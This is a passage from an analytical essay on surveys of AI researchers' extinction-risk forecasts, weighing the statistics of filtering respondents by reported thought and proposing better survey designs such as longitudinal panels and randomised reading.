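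The corrected estimate can fall outside the range, because s can be below 0 if people who took up the subject were less worried to begin with, or above 1 if thinking makes people less worried. It would be about 16% if s were −1 and about 2.7% if s were 2.

The correction also assumes that thinking moves people towards the truth. Even if an experiment showed that a year of reading raises a typical researcher's estimate from 5% to 9%, the reading might have misled them, and the uncorrected 5% could be closer to the actual risk.

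### Bias and sample size

A filter may reduce bias, but it leaves fewer answers to average. If the people an analyst keeps have a shared bias of b, and their individual answers vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of σ, then the average of n answers has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Filtering is worthwhile if it reduces b² by more than it increases σ²/n. The table below applies this to the 655 answers to ESPAI's extinction question with the 100-year limit. It assumes that the standard deviation is 2.4 in log-odds, which roughly fits the spread of ESPAI's answers, and that the people who pass the filter have no bias.

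| Who counts | Answers | Standard error (log-odds) | Bias in the full sample above which filtering helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 655 | 0.09 | |
| "A lot" or "a great deal" of thought | about 268 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| "A great deal" only | about 67 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

A bias of 0.28 is roughly the difference between 5% and 6.5%. Even the strict filter would therefore make the estimate more accurate if it removed a modest bias, so sample size isn't the main objection to filtering a survey as large as ESPAI. Sample size matters much more in a panel of 30, where keeping a tenth would leave three people and a standard error of about 1.4, more than twice the gap between ESPAI's thought groups.

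Removing people from a group reduces its accuracy less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Cooke recorded where true values fell within experts' ranges in 40 panels, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If their errors had that correlation, cutting a group from 100 people to 10 would increase its typical error by only about 7%, whereas with independent errors it would more than triple. Cooke advises people who want better forecasts to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". Budescu and Chen's results for inflation partly fit this advice. The group forecast was most accurate with only the top six contributors, but with fewer than three it was worse than the average of all the economists.

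But those researchers identified the better experts by their performance. Filtering people by how much thought they report may replace one bias with another, removing people who know too little and keeping people who took up the subject because they were worried. The table's assumption that the filtered group is unbiased is therefore the weakest part of the calculation, and a larger survey wouldn't make it more reliable.

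### The argument over filtering

Supporters of a filter can argue that people who have barely considered a question have no real opinion to survey, so they have to make up a number on the spot, and the question's wording may determine that number. AI researchers' answers do depend heavily on wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when HLMI would reach fixed probabilities, and asked others how probable it would be by fixed dates. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents as a group also expected machines to be able to do every *task* by 2047 but every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

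Careless answers can also distort an average instead of cancelling out, because when the right answer is near zero, a guess can be much too high but only slightly too low. If nine in ten respondents say 1% and the rest pick numbers at random between 0% and 100%, the mean is about 6%.

Opponents of a filter can reply that the median in this example would still be about 1%, so analysts can deal with careless answers without discarding anyone. They can also ask for evidence that people who have thought less are more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues assigned wordings at random, so anyone with the anonymised responses could compare the effect of wording on people who had thought more and people who had thought less. If the effect was the same in both groups, the filter would shrink the sample without fixing the problem.

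The main argument against a filter is that it selects for worry as well as knowledge. Even a weak tendency for worried people to study the subject could produce the whole gap in ESPAI. Knowing more may not make people more even-handed either. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes a 2006 study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which people evaluated arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and attitudes polarised more among participants who knew more about politics.

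Supporters can answer that specialists in every field, including climate scientists, select themselves, and that a biased expert may still be closer to the truth than an unbiased person who knows nothing. This is a good reason not to dismiss respondents who have thought a lot about AI risk, but analysts would need evidence that the extra thought made people more accurate to justify dropping everyone else. Nobody has that evidence for forecasts of extinction.

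### Better survey design

Much of this uncertainty comes from what surveys ask. Existing projects already include most of the features that would help, but usually separately:

| Feature | Where it exists | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Results by amount of thought | ESPAI, 2023 | Published only as medians and an inconsistent table |
| Beliefs before exposure to the arguments | Harvard event | Many people already knew the arguments, and there was no control group |
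| A check that people understand both sides | *Roots of Disagreement* | 22 participants |
| Repeated forecasts from the same people | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Began in 2025 |
| Reading assigned at random | Field's survey | Under five minutes of reading, 111 participants |

The simplest improvement is to publish results for every step of the thought scale, without dropping anyone. Organisers could give the number of respondents, the median and the quartiles for each step, broken down by question wording and region. Readers could then apply their own weights and see how much the combined forecast changes.

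*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for occupations. It also reweights the answers so that respondents match the people the researchers originally hoped to recruit on observable traits, which left the main conclusions unchanged. Reweighting can't correct for differences in worry that are unrelated to those traits.

Surveys could also ask what respondents believed before they studied AI risk and what first drew them to it, such as a course requirement, a friend's recommendation or an existing fear of catastrophe. If people who came to the subject by accident were as worried as those who sought it out, selection would be a less convincing explanation for why attention and worry go together. But people may misremember what they used to think, so it would be better to ask new PhD students for their estimates and ask them again several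 years later.

Organisers could test knowledge by asking respondents for the strongest arguments for and against worry, and having people from each side mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. This would be fairer to critics than asking about terms that safety researchers coined. Some respondents should give their forecasts before the test and others after it, because the test may affect the forecasts. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites an experiment in which people's confidence was more accurate after they listed reasons they might be wrong.

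Following the same people over time would show whether they become more worried before or after they start paying more attention. Murphy and colleagues plan to survey their 339 experts monthly for at least three years and to start repeating earlier questions in the second year. They pay the experts for accuracy on questions that resolve, and will examine how short-run accuracy relates to long-run forecasts.

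Asking people the same question twice within a few weeks would also show how noisy their answers are. If low-thought respondents gave much less consistent answers, the case for giving them less weight would be stronger. The organisers could also average each person's two answers, which reduced errors in one experiment cited in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* by 6% when people answered again immediately and by 16% when they answered again after three weeks.

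Only random assignment would separate the effect of reading from the reasons people choose to read. Organisers could randomly assign researchers to read several hours of arguments for worry, the best replies, both in random order, or something unrelated, and then ask for their estimates months later. If answers varied as much as in the filter example, the study would need about 230 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 in log-odds, and about 910 per group for half that difference. Field's survey had fewer than 30 people for each text, while ESPAI's 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, enough for four groups of 230 but not four of 910.
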